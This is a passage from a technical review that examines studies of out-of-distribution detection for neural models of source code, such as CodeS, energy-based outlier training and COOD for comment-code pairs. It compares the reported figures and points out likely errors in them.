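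Classifier errors, as well as the number of classes, may explain why MSP did worse on the larger datasets. Familiar programs that the classifier mislabels also tend to have a low top probability, so MSP can wrongly flag them as unfamiliar. The convolutional network misclassified 3% of the known-task programs in Python75 and 17.5% in Python800-S. A more accurate classifier might therefore improve detection. On the random split of Python800-S, GraphCodeBERT labelled 96.7% of the ID programs correctly, compared with 77.9% for the convolutional network. Hu and colleagues measured the accuracy of GraphCodeBERT and two other pretrained models, but they ran the detectors only on the convolutional network.

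The 91.3% for Python75 also depends on just ten unseen tasks from one random split. Even a thousand solutions to one task provide little evidence about other tasks. Hendrycks and Gimpel's results on text varied widely between datasets, so another ten tasks could well have given a noticeably different figure.

### ODIN's results point to a fault

The ODIN figures probably don't reflect how well the method works. On two random splits, where there was nothing to detect and AUROC should have been close to 50%, ODIN scored 62.8% and 37.6%. With 48,000 programs on each side, as in Python800-S, chance would typically move AUROC by only about 0.2 points.

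The preprint's appendix gives a stronger reason for doubt. With a temperature of 1 and no nudge to the input, ODIN is the same formula as MSP, so it must give the same AUROC. Hu and colleagues report that temperatures of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 all gave the same results. Yet without a nudge, their ODIN had an AUROC of 13.1% on the unseen tasks of Python800-S, where MSP had 78.9%. Unless "the same results" only means that the conclusions did not change, at least one of the two calculations is wrong. MSP passed the random-split control and ODIN failed it, so any error is more likely to be in the ODIN code.

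ODIN's result of 13.1% means that it usually ranked the unseen tasks as more familiar than the known ones. Reversing its scores would raise the result to 86.9%, better than MSP, but would lower its result on Python75 from 61.4% to 38.6%. A user who had only familiar programs could not know whether to reverse the scores.

ODIN does poorly even without its nudge, so the difficulty of applying the nudge to discrete code tokens does not explain the failure either. Hu and colleagues tried eleven step sizes from 0 (no nudge) to 0.2, and AUROC on the unseen tasks of Python800-S stayed between 13.1% and 13.7%.

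### Mahalanobis and outlier exposure

Mahalanobis roughly passed the control and detected unseen tasks in two of the three datasets. Its results depended more on the step size of the nudge than ODIN's did. On Python75 its AUROC ranged from 69.2% to 78.3% with no clear trend, and on the random split of Python800-S it ranged from 47.2% to 53.2%. Differences of a few points are therefore probably noise, and the 53.1% on the unseen tasks of Python800-S is not distinguishable from chance. MSP's advantage does not depend on the step size, because MSP beat even the best Mahalanobis setting by at least eight points on every dataset.

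Mahalanobis also fell almost to chance on images in Zhang and colleagues' near-OOD test with 1,000 classes, while MSP lost much less. So the weak result on Python800-S may be due more to the number of classes than to code. Lee and colleagues designed Mahalanobis for embeddings, but Hu and colleagues describe it as a score computed from the classifier's output and don't name the layer they used. A different layer might have given a different result.

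The results for outlier exposure are harder to interpret, because they depend on the example outliers, and Hu and colleagues do not identify theirs. An AUROC of 61.1% or 50.5% could mean that the method fails on code, or only that the outliers were unsuitable. Training may also have gone wrong on Python800-S, where AUROC was exactly 50.00% on the random split and on two of the same-class splits, as it would be if the network gave every program the same score. The retrained network's accuracy would help to settle this, but Hu and colleagues report accuracy only for the original network.

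### Do detectors from other fields fail on code?

The preprint and the conference paper have the same detector results but summarise them differently. In the preprint's abstract, Hu and colleagues write that only softmax-based detectors perform well on CodeS, while in the 2023 paper's abstract they write that detectors from other domains "do not generalize to source code". The later wording is too strong, because MSP is itself a detector from another domain, which Hendrycks and Gimpel had tested on images and text, and it transferred to code without modification. Using the published formulas, MSP beat chance on all three datasets and Mahalanobis on two, which is transfer in the weakest sense.

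The results support a narrower claim, that the more elaborate detectors did not improve on the baseline on this network. If that held for other code models, it would matter to anyone choosing a detector, but one small convolutional network is not enough to establish it. In *Open Horizons* (2025), a comparison of detectors on three image networks, the ranking changed with the network. The energy score had the highest AUROC on two convolutional networks (64.6% and 70.6%), where Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours did poorly. With CLIP, a network pretrained on pictures and captions, a distance-based score was slightly ahead, at 88.0% against 87.5% for energy. The ranking could also change from one code model to another.

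Hu and colleagues planned to investigate why the detectors did badly and to try measures from software testing, such as neuron coverage, which records the parts of a network that an input activates. In the follow-up paper *CodeS+* (2026), Shi, Hu and colleagues report experiments on several pretrained code models and again conclude that detectors from other domains do not generalise to code. The two papers share several authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an independent replication would be.

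### Energy scores on a different pair of collections

CodeS has no results for the energy score. *Towards Robust Models of Code via Energy-Based Learning on Auxiliary Datasets* (Bui and Yu, 2022) tests it on a tree-based convolutional network. The familiar data were the 52,000 C programs of POJ, a standard dataset whose 104 classes are programming problems. The unfamiliar data were 60,000 C programs drawn at random from Project CodeNet, after they removed likely copies with the clone detector NiCad. Bui and Yu split both sets into 70% for training, 20% for testing and 10% for validation.

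They trained one version of the network on POJ alone with the usual classification loss. For the other, they added the energy margin loss of Liu and colleagues, with 42,000 of the CodeNet programs as example outliers.

| Training | Score | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| POJ only | MSP | 99.71% |
| POJ only | Energy | 68.62% |
| POJ with CodeNet outliers | Energy | 0.00% |

Bui and Yu treat OOD as the positive class, so FPR95 here is the share of familiar programs wrongly flagged. With MSP, catching 95% of the CodeNet programs would mean flagging about 10,370 of the 10,400 POJ test programs. Random scores would flag 95% of them, so MSP was worse than guessing at this threshold. Energy on the same network was better than guessing but would still have flagged more than two thirds of the POJ programs.

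The perfect score after outlier training is weak evidence that the network can recognise unfamiliar code in general, because the 12,000 CodeNet test programs came from the same random sample as the 42,000 training outliers. The network could succeed by learning what distinguishes CodeNet from POJ. Contest sites differ in their input formats, preferred headers and users' habits, and any of these differences might be enough. The result shows that a tree-based network can learn to separate two collections after seeing thousands of examples of each. Testing the more general ability would require outliers from a third source. Yan and colleagues, who later tried outlier training on code with comments, call this setting weakly supervised and distinguish it from detection without any outliers.

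The CodeNet programs may not all solve unseen tasks. NiCad finds programs with similar text, so it can miss quite different solutions to the same simple problem. If a CodeNet problem also appears in POJ, the classifier has a correct label for its solutions, but Bui and Yu still counted them as unfamiliar.

### The withdrawn preprint

A more serious reason to treat these figures with care is that the three FPR95 values in the 2022 paper are identical, to two decimal places, to those in a withdrawn preprint. *Energy-bounded Learning for Robust Models of Code* (Bui, 2021), with Yu as co-author, reported an earlier version of the experiment, and Bui later withdrew it because of flaws in the experiments. The 2022 paper removes clones, a step the preprint does not mention. Removing programs and drawing a new sample would normally change such figures at least slightly. Perhaps Bui had already removed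 the clones and did not say so, or perhaps the numbers come from the old experiment. The 2022 paper does not discuss the withdrawal.

The preprint covers more networks and a second task, predicting the names of Java methods, but its results contain inconsistencies. ODIN has an FPR95 of exactly 74.58% in four different experiments, across three networks, two tasks and two programming languages. Elsewhere, one network reportedly flags only 5.34% of familiar methods while catching 95% of the outliers. Bui defines the best threshold as the one that maximises the difference between these two rates. That difference must therefore be at least 89.66 points, so the best threshold can flag at most 10.34% of familiar methods, but Bui reports that it flagged 64%.

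The preprint also lists the candidate margins for the energy loss in the same reversed order as the original paper by Liu and colleagues. This may only be a copied misprint, since the reported separation after training is almost perfect, but anyone repeating the experiment would have to resolve it.

### Why MSP did well in one study and badly in the other

MSP was the only consistently useful detector in CodeS, but it was worse than guessing in Bui and Yu's experiment. The two studies used different data, networks and measures.

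Hu and colleagues held out tasks from the same collection, whereas Bui and Yu took their unfamiliar programs from another one. This makes the disagreement more puzzling, because outliers from another collection are usually easier to detect in images and text, so one would expect MSP to do better in Bui and Yu's experiment.

In the withdrawn preprint, MSP did just as badly on two networks that read tokens in order, a recurrent network and a transformer, as it did on the tree-based network. If those figures are even roughly right, the use of syntax trees is not the cause of MSP's poor results, although a tree-based network might grow confident for different reasons than one that reads tokens.

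The difference in measures alone could explain why the published results disagree. Hu and colleagues report AUROC but not FPR95, while Bui and Yu's 2022 paper reports FPR95 but not AUROC. Suppose that 90% of the unfamiliar programs score lower than every familiar program, and the other 10% score higher. AUROC is then 90%. To catch 95% of the unfamiliar programs, the detector has to flag half of the high-scoring ones and therefore all the familiar programs, which score lower. FPR95 is then 100% by Bui and Yu's definition. Under the other definition, where the detector accepts 95% of the familiar programs, it is 10%. MSP is prone to this problem because it gives some unfamiliar inputs a probability very close to 1.

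The withdrawn preprint reports that MSP has an AUROC of 14.7% on the tree-based network and between 9.7% and 25.5% across all four networks trained to classify POJ programs. If these figures are correct, the networks were usually more confident about CodeNet programs than about POJ programs. This is a much worse failure than a few overconfident outliers would cause.

Energy has an AUROC of 74.1% on the same tree-based network, which is difficult to reconcile with MSP's result. Both scores come from the same logits. For MSP to rank the programs backwards while energy ranks them correctly, the unfamiliar programs must have lower logits overall but a larger gap between the highest logit and the rest. For example, a familiar program with logits of (8, 7, 1) and an unfamiliar one with (5, −1, −2) would have MSPs of 0.73 and 0.997, and energy-based scores of 8.3 and 5.0. But the preprint gives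 the network an accuracy of 95% on POJ, and a classifier that accurate should not often give two classes similar logits on familiar programs.

A sign error would be a simpler explanation. If someone computed AUROC with the MSP scores reversed, the true figures would be 85.3% for the tree-based network and between 74.5% and 90.3% across all four networks, close to the 78.9% to 91.3% that Hu and colleagues found. The error would also produce an FPR95 near 100%. This is conjecture, and neither the preprint nor the 2022 paper confirms it. Recomputing MSP on the tree-based network, with the direction of the score checked, would test it easily.

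## What changes when only the tokens or the syntax tree differ?

The classifier has no correct label for a program that solves an unseen task. In the other CodeS splits, every test program solves a task that the classifier has learned, and differs from the training programs only in its author, date, tokens or syntax tree. Hu and colleagues ran the same convolutional network and four detectors on these same-class shifts. A low AUROC here is not necessarily a failure, because the classifier may still label the programs correctly.

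### How the four splits work

Hu and colleagues split the programs within each task, so that every task has as many solutions in the in-distribution (ID) test set as in the out-of-distribution (OOD) test set. Each task in Java250-S and Python800-S supplies 180 training programs, 60 ID test programs and 60 OOD test programs. Each Python75 task supplies 732, 134 and 134, respectively.

For the programmer split, they choose some programmers at random for each task and put their submissions on the OOD side, a procedure that they took from Li and colleagues. One of their examples contrasts two solutions to a task that asks whether three numbers are evenly spaced. A programmer on the ID side wrote the test on one line:

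```
print('YES') if b-a == c-b else print('NO')
```

A programmer on the OOD side spread it over four:

```
if b-a == c-b:
    print('YES')
else:
    print('NO')
```

Both versions print the same answers. The date split treats the newest submissions to each task as OOD. It is available only for Python75, because the other two collections lack submission dates.

For the token split, Hu and colleagues count how often each type of token occurs in each program and look for tokens that only some solutions to a task use. Suppose most solutions to a task loop with `for` and a few with `while`. The `while` programs can then go to the OOD side, so that no training solution to this task contains `while`. Training solutions to other tasks may still contain it, which could lead the classifier to choose a wrong label.

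The tree split parses each program into a concrete syntax tree (CST) and computes the Robinson-Foulds distance between that tree and the tree of every other solution to the same task. The programs with the largest average distance go to the OOD side.

### A Robinson-Foulds distance on two small programs

Biologists use the Robinson-Foulds distance to compare evolutionary trees of the same set of species. Cutting a branch of a tree divides its leaves into two groups, and the distance counts the divisions that occur in only one of the trees:

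```
RF(T1, T2) = (divisions only in T1) + (divisions only in T2)
```

Indentation in Python gives a small example:

```
Program 1            Program 2
if a:                if a:
    b()                  b()
c()                      c()
```

Program 1 always calls `c`, while Program 2 calls it only if `a` is true. Keeping just the condition and the two calls as leaves, the trees are:

```
((a, b), c)          (a, (b, c))
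```

The root of a program's tree counts as an extra leaf. In Program 1, cutting the branch above the `if` statement separates a and b from c and the root. In Program 2, cutting the branch above the indented block separates b and c from a and the root. Every other cut removes a single leaf or the root, so it gives the same division in both trees. Each tree therefore has one division that the other lacks, and the distance is 1 + 1 = 2.

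The calculation works because the two trees have the same leaves, which two contest submissions rarely do. Suppose someone changes the names in Program 1 to `x`, `y` and `z`. If the names label the leaves, none of the five divisions in the original tree matches any of those in the new one, so the distance is 10. Renaming alone would then count as a change five times as large as an edit that alters what the program does. Replacing each name with its token type, or comparing only the leaves that both trees share, would avoid this, but Hu and colleagues do not explain which method they used.

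They give two example distances between submissions, 121 and 90, so they evidently did not scale the measure to between 0 and 1. Without scaling, the distance depends on program size. Two rooted trees with the same n leaves can differ by at most 2(n − 2), so a distance of 121 needs at least 63 leaves. Long solutions can be further from the rest than short ones, so the OOD side of the tree split probably contains many long solutions.

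Another network's accuracy in the same experiments also suggests that the tree split changes more than structure. This network treats a program as an unordered bag of tokens, so the arrangement of the tokens cannot affect its predictions. Its accuracy on Python75 still fell from 93.5% on the ID side of the tree split to 63.5% on the OOD side. Programs with unusual trees must therefore also have used different tokens, or used them in different proportions.

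### The maximum softmax probability follows the accuracy loss

For each split, the table shows the convolutional network's accuracy on both sides and the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The last column gives the highest AUROC that classification errors alone could produce.

| Dataset | Shift | Accuracy, ID / OOD | Loss in points | AUROC of MSP | Ceiling from errors alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
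| Python75 | Programmer | 96.5% / 96.5% | 0.1 | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| Python75 | Date | 97.5% / 92.6% | 4.9 | 57.9% | 52.4% |
| Python75 | Tree | 97.0% / 71.2% | 25.8 | 77.9% | 62.9% |
| Python75 | Token | 97.5% / 61.0% | 36.5 | 82.8% | 68.2% |
| Java250-S | Programmer | 85.9% / 82.8% | 3.0 | 53.7% | 51.5% |
| Java250-S | Tree | 86.7% / 75.9% | 10.8 | 60.3% | 55.4% |
| Java250-S | Token | 89.0% / 65.9% | 23.2 | 68.7% | 61.6% |
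| Python800-S | Tree | 77.9% / 77.8% | 0.1 | 49.7% | 50.1% |
| Python800-S | Programmer | 77.2% / 66.9% | 10.3 | 58.1% | 55.1% |
| Python800-S | Token | 79.3% / 53.8% | 25.4 | 64.5% | 62.7% |

Hu and colleagues point out that, within each dataset, MSP detects new programs better when the classifier loses more accuracy on them. When the classifier stays accurate, MSP's detection stays close to chance, even though the programs come from unseen programmers or have unusual trees. This suggests that MSP responds more to the classifier's errors than to unfamiliar form.

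Errors cannot be the full explanation, though. Suppose that correctly classified programs had the same distribution of MSP scores on both sides of the split, and that misclassified programs did too. Let q be the probability that a random correctly classified program scores higher than a random misclassified one. Comparing all pairs of ID and OOD programs then gives:

```
AUROC = 1/2 + (q − 1/2) · (ID accuracy − OOD accuracy)
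```

When q is 1, its largest possible value, AUROC reaches a ceiling of 50% plus half the accuracy loss. For the token shift on Python75, that ceiling is 68.2%, but MSP reached 82.8%. MSP exceeds the ceiling in eight of the ten rows, and the other two are those with almost no accuracy loss. The top probability must therefore also have fallen on shifted programs that the classifier still labelled correctly, or fallen further than usual on those it got wrong. MSP seems to measure the overall effect of an unfamiliar form on the classifier, which includes more than added errors.

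This result is mixed for a user who wants to know when an answer is wrong. The network still classified 61% of the token-shifted Python75 programs correctly, and MSP may have flagged many of those too. Hu and colleagues do not report AUROC separately for correct and incorrect answers, which would show how many of the warnings were useful. AUROC also does not show how much accuracy fell. Accuracy dropped by about 25 points on both the tree split of Python75 and the token split of Python800-S, but AUROC was 77.9% on the first and only 64.5% on the second.

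Hu and colleagues conclude that changes of programmer or date have a negligible effect, while shifts in tokens or syntax trees are harder to handle. The averages support this, with a mean loss of 4.5 points for programmer shifts and 12.2 for tree shifts, but on Python800-S the network lost 10.3 points with unseen programmers and 0.1 with unusual trees. Their argument is also partly circular, because they use the detectors to judge whether the shifts are real and then evaluate the detectors on those same shifts.

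### The other detectors on the same splits

ODIN, a variant of MSP that adds temperature scaling and a small input perturbation, scored highest of any detector on a same-class shift, with 83.2% on unseen programmers in Python75. This score is more likely to come from the fault suggested by ODIN's results on unseen tasks than from sensitivity to personal style. Sensitivity to style would fit with the classifier losing almost no accuracy on those programs, but ODIN also failed the random-split control on the same data, and it scored only 49.4% on unseen programmers in Java250-S and 46.3% in Python800-S.

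The Mahalanobis method scored slightly above chance on the token and tree splits of Python75, at 56.7% and 57.8%, and close to chance on both splits in the other datasets. It missed most of what MSP detected. Its best result elsewhere was 54.3% on unseen programmers in Python800-S, where the classifier did lose accuracy.

Outlier exposure reached 62.5% on unseen programmers in Python800-S, its highest score on any split and slightly above MSP. On the tree split of Python75, Hu and colleagues report 57.84% for both outlier exposure and Mahalanobis. The Mahalanobis figure also appears in the detailed results in their appendix, so if one of the two is a copying error, it is probably the outlier exposure figure.

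### Pretrained models lose less accuracy

Hu and colleagues also measured how much accuracy three pretrained transformers lost on OOD data. The table gives the loss in points, and a minus sign means the transformer was more accurate on the OOD data.

| Network | Python75, token / tree | Java250-S, token / tree | Python800-S, token / tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 36.5 / 25.8 | 23.2 / 10.8 | 25.4 / 0.1 |
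| Bag of tokens | 48.9 / 30.1 | 41.0 / 25.2 | 36.9 / −1.4 |
| RoBERTa | 3.3 / 12.8 | 9.1 / 9.3 | 8.5 / −1.6 |
| CodeBERT | 1.6 / 12.5 | 7.7 / 8.8 | 7.5 / −1.6 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 2.1 / 12.4 | 7.4 / 8.5 | unclear / −1.6 |

On the token-shifted programs of Python800-S, RoBERTa and CodeBERT were still 88.5% and 89.9% accurate. The better of the two simple networks was 53.8% accurate according to the results table, or 53.4% according to the text. GraphCodeBERT's entry for this split is probably a copying error, because it is identical to CodeBERT's entry for the syntax-tree split, including a gain of 1.58 points.

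The token shift hurts the simple networks most, but for the pretrained models the tree shift is slightly worse on Java250-S and much worse on Python75. One reason may be that a network trained from scratch learns little or nothing about tokens that are rare or absent in its training data, whereas pretraining data usually includes those tokens. Transformers of this kind also split rare words into smaller pieces that are already in their vocabulary. Neither advantage helps much with an unusually long or oddly arranged program.

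Hu and colleagues credit the models' resilience to pretraining on several programming languages. But RoBERTa was pretrained on English text, and it lost only one or two points more than CodeBERT on the token splits. Most of the benefit may therefore come from pretraining of any kind, or from the larger transformer network itself.

Some splits did not lower the pretrained models' accuracy. On the newest Python75 submissions, their accuracy was about 1.4 points higher than on the older ones, while the convolutional network's was 4.9 points lower. On the unseen programmers of Python800-S, the pretrained models gained between 0.4 and 1.0 points, while the convolutional network lost 10.3. Li and colleagues likewise found that the effect of a shift depends on the model's architecture, and that newer versions of a project had little effect on accuracy in their tests of code summarisation and completion.

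These results make it unsafe to apply the convolutional network's MSP figures to a pretrained model. CodeBERT's accuracy fell by 1.6 points on the token split of Python75, so errors alone could raise MSP's AUROC to at most 50.8%. A score near chance would be acceptable on this split, because CodeBERT labels 96.9% of the shifted programs correctly.

The negative conclusion about detectors in *CodeS+* is harder to interpret for the same reason. *CodeS+*, by Shi and colleagues, adds splits by the complexity of program elements, such as the number of nodes in a program's control-flow graph, which records the order in which its statements can run. It reports that pretrained code models perform significantly worse under distribution shift. Whether a low AUROC on one of these splits is a failure depends on how much accuracy the model lost on that split.

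### Edits that preserve behaviour

The CodeS splits sort programs that people wrote, so a program with an unusual tree may also be longer, use a different algorithm or have a less experienced author. A more controlled test would take one program, rename its variables or rearrange its statements without changing what it does, and compare the detector's score before and after. If only the score changes, the detector is reacting to form, but if the classifier's answer changes too, the warning may be justified.

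Changing only the form of a function can change a model's prediction. *On-the-Fly Input Adaptation for Reliable Code Intelligence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) rewrites functions that a vulnerability classifier seems likely to get wrong. It tries behaviour-preserving edits, such as renaming variables and restructuring control flow, and keeps the version with the best reliability score. CodeBERT's accuracy rose from 63.4% to 71.5%, so the edits must have changed its prediction for at least 8% of the functions. GraphCodeBERT gained only 2.3 points, from 63.0% to 65.3%. This may be because it also takes the data-flow graph as input, which stays the same when variables are renamed. But the two models also differ in their pretraining, and the search for edits may have been less successful on one of them.

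Rathnasuriya and Yang also tried adjusting the embedding instead of the text, moving it in the direction that raises the reliability score, much as ODIN nudges pixels. This raised accuracy further, to 76.8% for CodeBERT and 68.3% for GraphCodeBERT, and took 2 to 3 seconds per function, compared with 50 to 59 seconds for rewriting the code. A nudge can therefore help a code model even though code tokens are discrete. But the experiment measured accuracy, so it does not show that the nudge separates familiar programs from unfamiliar ones.

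Other studies of changed programs also don't test detectors. *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* (2020) applied behaviour-preserving edits to Java programs and tested three networks, code2vec, code2seq and a graph network, on one task. *SimSCOOD*, by Hajipour, Yu and colleagues, simulated shifts in several properties of code and studied how models behaved under each fine-tuning method. Both designs would suit a test of detectors, since the researchers control what changes.

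If a model's tokenizer discards spacing, a reformatted program reaches the network unchanged, so no detector based on that network's outputs can react to the reformatting. The same holds for renaming if preprocessing replaces every name with a generic symbol. Such a detector would raise fewer false alarms on programs from a new project, but it could never warn about an error caused by a misleading name.

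### Detectors on tree and graph networks

All the detector scores in CodeS come from a network that processes tokens in order. The tree-split result shows how such a network responds to programs with unusual syntax trees, and a network that takes the tree as input might respond quite differently. No study seems to run the same detectors on token, tree and graph models of the same programs and report each result separately. Bui and Yu report energy and MSP results for a tree-based network on contest programs, but their published comparison has no matching token model.

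In *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization*, Wang, Lenihan and Wang (2025) present Prom, a tool that looks for likely mispredictions instead of unfamiliar inputs. It compares each prediction with held-out examples whose features resemble those of the new program, then uses a majority vote of four scoring formulas to decide whether to reject the prediction. They applied it to 13 models, including recurrent networks, transformers and a graph network. Over five tasks, it caught 96% of the mispredictions on average, and 86% of its rejections were correct.

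One of the tasks compares a recurrent network with a graph network and also includes a third classifier. The models predict whether a small OpenCL program will run faster on a computer's main processor or its graphics processor, and the test programs come from benchmark collections absent from training. Averaged over the three models, Prom caught all the mispredictions, but only 58% of its decisions to accept or reject were correct, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.74. If 58% of the predictions were wrong, a detector that rejected every prediction would score nearly the same, with 100% recall, 58% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.73. Prom therefore probably rejected almost everything on this task, whichever network it was checking. Wang and colleagues suggest that the probabilities of a two-class model give Prom too little information, which would apply equally to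 token and graph models.

The clearest detector scores for a graph network come from compiled programs. In *Residual Community Prototypes Under-Reject Held-Out Malware Families in FCG-MFD*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to identify a malicious program's family from its function-call graph, where each node is a function and each edge is a call. The network receives only features such as how many functions call a given function and how many it calls, without names or instructions. After removing duplicates, they held out five malware families in turn and trained three networks for each. This is new-class shift, so a detector should flag the held-out programs.

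| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 60.1% | 71.5% |
| Entropy of the class probabilities | 61.5% | 71.0% |
| Energy | 60.7% | 77.4% |
| Distance, with basic graph statistics | 52.0% | 89.4% |
| Distance, with community statistics | 53.2% | 91.6% |

Here FPR95 is the share of familiar programs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. The distance scores measure how far a program is from the centre of the nearest known family, after adding eight statistics to the network's embedding. The basic statistics describe size, density and numbers of calls. The community statistics describe clusters of functions that call one another, and exclude whatever a linear model can predict from the basic statistics.

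The scores based on class outputs did better than the distances, just as MSP did better than Mahalanobis on the convolutional network in CodeS. With thresholds chosen to accept about 95% of familiar programs, the two distance scores rejected only 3.9% and 4.5% of the unfamiliar ones, no better than rejecting 5% of all programs at random. But both are ordinary distances with extra features, so these results give little evidence of how the Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour score would do on the embedding alone. The classifier was also weak, with an average F1 score of 0.25 across the known families, and MSP can hardly identify an unknown family when the network is already unsure about the known ones. The earlier *Representation learning with function call graph transformations for malware open set recognition* (2022) trains the network on transformed call graphs so that distances separate unknown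 families better, which may be a fairer test of distance scores than adding statistics to a finished embedding.

Adding the community statistics helped with some families and hurt with others. Compared with the basic statistics, they raised AUROC by 11.3 points for winwebsec and lowered it by 7.7 for WannaCry. Zhu and colleagues also found that the resulting distance still depended on graph size, with a correlation of about −0.4 between the score and the number of functions. Larger programs tended to score as more familiar, whether or not the network had been trained on their family. A detector built on tree or graph structure can therefore sort programs partly by size, as the unscaled Robinson-Foulds distance probably does.

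## Do text detectors work on models that read code together with comments?

In the experiments on code so far, the detectors received only the program as input. Code-search models such as GraphCodeBERT also take comments as input. A user types a description, and the model returns the function whose embedding is closest to the description's. A comment-code pair can be unfamiliar because the comment is unfamiliar, the code is unfamiliar, or the comment describes a different function. Yan and colleagues built a benchmark that covers all three cases and used it to test the text detectors of Zhou and colleagues, along with two new detectors, COOD and COOD+, which score how well a comment matches its code.

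### Four kinds of unfamiliar pair

The familiar data are Python and Java functions from CodeSearchNet, a collection of GitHub functions, each with the first line of its documentation as the comment. Suppose that one comment is "Return the largest value in the list" and that it belongs to this function:

```
def largest(values):
    best = values[0]
    for v in values:
        if v > best:
            best = v
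    return best
```

Yan and colleagues produce out-of-distribution (OOD) pairs in four ways, which would look roughly like this:

| Kind | Comment | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | "How do I get the biggest number in a list?" | `max(numbers)` |
| Mismatched | "Open a connection to the server" | Unchanged |
| Shuffled comment | "Return the list value in the largest" | Unchanged |
| Misused variable | Unchanged | Last line becomes `return v` |

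Each Stack Overflow pair consists of a user's question and its accepted answer. These pairs are in the same programming language as the familiar GitHub pairs, and Yan and colleagues matched their lengths so that a detector could not succeed by measuring length. The mismatched pairs combine each function with another function's comment. For the third kind, an algorithm shuffles 20% of the comment's words but leaves punctuation and common words such as "the" in place. For the fourth, a mutation algorithm replaces one variable with another that is available at that point in the code. The program usually still runs, but in the example it returns the last value in the list.

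Code search has no fixed list of classes, so the distinction between new-class and same-class shift applies only loosely. A mismatched pair is the closest to new-class shift, because its code is the wrong answer to its comment. In the other three kinds, the code is still a sensible answer, and many users would want the search engine to return it, perhaps with a warning about any bug.

### Text detectors notice a new source but miss the bug

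The maximum softmax probability (MSP) and the energy score need class outputs, and the Mahalanobis score needs classes, but a code search model has neither. Yan and colleagues therefore turned code search into a binary classification task, deciding whether a comment describes a piece of code. They fine-tuned GraphCodeBERT on this task once with each of the two contrastive losses that Zhou and colleagues had tested on text. The table gives AUROC in per cent, with Python before Java.

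| Loss and score | Stack Overflow | Mismatched | Shuffled comment | Misused variable | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive, MSP | 78.2 / 85.2 | 49.8 / 58.9 | 60.9 / 58.5 | 49.2 / 49.0 | 60.8 / 62.9 |
| Supervised contrastive, energy | 77.8 / 84.0 | 65.1 / 55.3 | 61.2 / 60.1 | 49.6 / 49.1 | 65.1 / 62.1 |
| Supervised contrastive, Mahalanobis | 73.3 / 82.2 | 73.2 / 79.2 | 68.0 / 64.6 | 53.9 / 46.6 | 68.7 / 68.1 |
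| Margin, MSP | 81.2 / 85.2 | 53.5 / 59.1 | 62.2 / 59.5 | 48.7 / 49.4 | 63.1 / 63.3 |
| Margin, energy | 82.6 / 83.4 | 62.6 / 44.9 | 63.0 / 59.3 | 48.3 / 49.6 | 66.0 / 59.5 |
| Margin, Mahalanobis | 53.1 / 50.4 | 62.5 / 67.1 | 49.2 / 48.4 | 51.1 / 46.7 | 54.3 / 53.0 |

Five of the six combinations clearly beat chance on Stack Overflow pairs, but none detected misused variables. The text detectors therefore transfer to a change of source, though only in the weakest sense. Even on the Stack Overflow pairs, they did worse than on text, where MSP reached 90.4% and 93.0% in Zhou and colleagues' experiments with the same two losses and outliers from other text datasets. The code test is probably harder, because GitHub and Stack Overflow both combine English with the same programming language, while film reviews and online discussions have much less in common.

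The detectors' ranking on text did not carry over to this model. Mahalanobis with the margin loss was Zhou and colleagues' best combination on text, at 99.5%, but it is the worst here.

The yes-or-no question also puts MSP at a disadvantage on mismatched pairs. A classifier needs mismatched pairs in its training data to learn when to answer "no", so these pairs belong to one of its two classes. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 for a matching pair and 0.01 for a mismatched one, it is right both times, and MSP is 0.99 both times. A good classifier would therefore produce an AUROC close to 50%. Using the probability of "yes" as the score would avoid the problem. Yan and colleagues write that the baselines rely on confidence in the "aligned" class, which could mean this score, but they define MSP as the highest probability of any class, and the 49.8% for Python fits that definition better.

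### COOD scores the match between comment and code

COOD does without the classifier. It fine-tunes GraphCodeBERT to embed comments and functions separately, with the same weights for both, and its familiarity score is the cosine similarity s between the two embeddings. Training uses only familiar pairs, in batches of N = 64. For comments t_i and functions c_i, the loss is

```
L = −(1/2N) · sum over i of
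      log[ exp(s(t_i, c_i)/τ) / sum over j of exp(s(t_i, c_j)/τ) ]
    + log[ exp(s(t_i, c_i)/τ) / sum over j of exp(s(t_j, c_i)/τ) ]
```

The first logarithm improves as each comment becomes more similar to its own function relative to the other functions in the batch, and the second does the same for each function relative to the other comments. With the temperature τ at 0.07, a right function whose similarity to the comment is 0.2 higher than a wrong one's is about 17 times as probable (exp(0.2/0.07) ≈ 17).

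| Kind | AUROC, Python / Java | FPR95, Python / Java |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 86.6% / 92.3% | 48.3% / 40.1% |
| Mismatched | 99.9% / 99.4% | 0.2% / 0.4% |
| Shuffled comment | 72.8% / 75.8% | 85.2% / 86.9% |
| Misused variable | 49.2% / 48.7% | 93.6% / 95.0% |
| Overall | 80.5% / 79.1% | 52.3% / 56.0% |

COOD beats all six text baselines on the first three kinds. Its near-perfect result on mismatched pairs is less surprising because it is trained to tell them from matched pairs. In every batch, the loss pushes each comment away from 63 functions it does not describe. Yan and colleagues call COOD unsupervised, and nobody has to collect outliers for it, but the mismatched pairs in each batch serve as example outliers for one of the four kinds.

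COOD is no better than guessing at detecting misused variables. The comment still describes the function well, and one wrong name among dozens of tokens probably changes the embedding very little. A misused variable normally also changes an edge of the data-flow graph that GraphCodeBERT reads, but this evidently has little effect on the similarity.

The overall figures depend on how many outliers of each kind are in the test set. When every kind is compared with the same familiar pairs, the overall AUROC is the average of the separate AUROCs, weighted by the number of outlier pairs of each kind. *Advancing Software Development and Evolution through Multimodal Learning* (Yan, 2025), a dissertation with a chapter on the same experiments, lists 2,983 Stack Overflow pairs in the Python test set but only 1,693 with a misused variable. With equal numbers of each kind, COOD's overall AUROC for Python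 would be 77.1% instead of 80.5%.

A fairer test of the text scores could treat each candidate function as a class, as COOD's loss does, and compute MSP or energy over the candidates instead of turning search into a yes-or-no question. A comment with a similarity of 0.8 to one function and 0.1 to the rest would get a high top probability, while a comment with a similarity of 0.3 to every function would get a low one. Yan and colleagues report neither this baseline nor the nearest-neighbour score, which needs no classes.

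### COOD+ learns from labelled outliers

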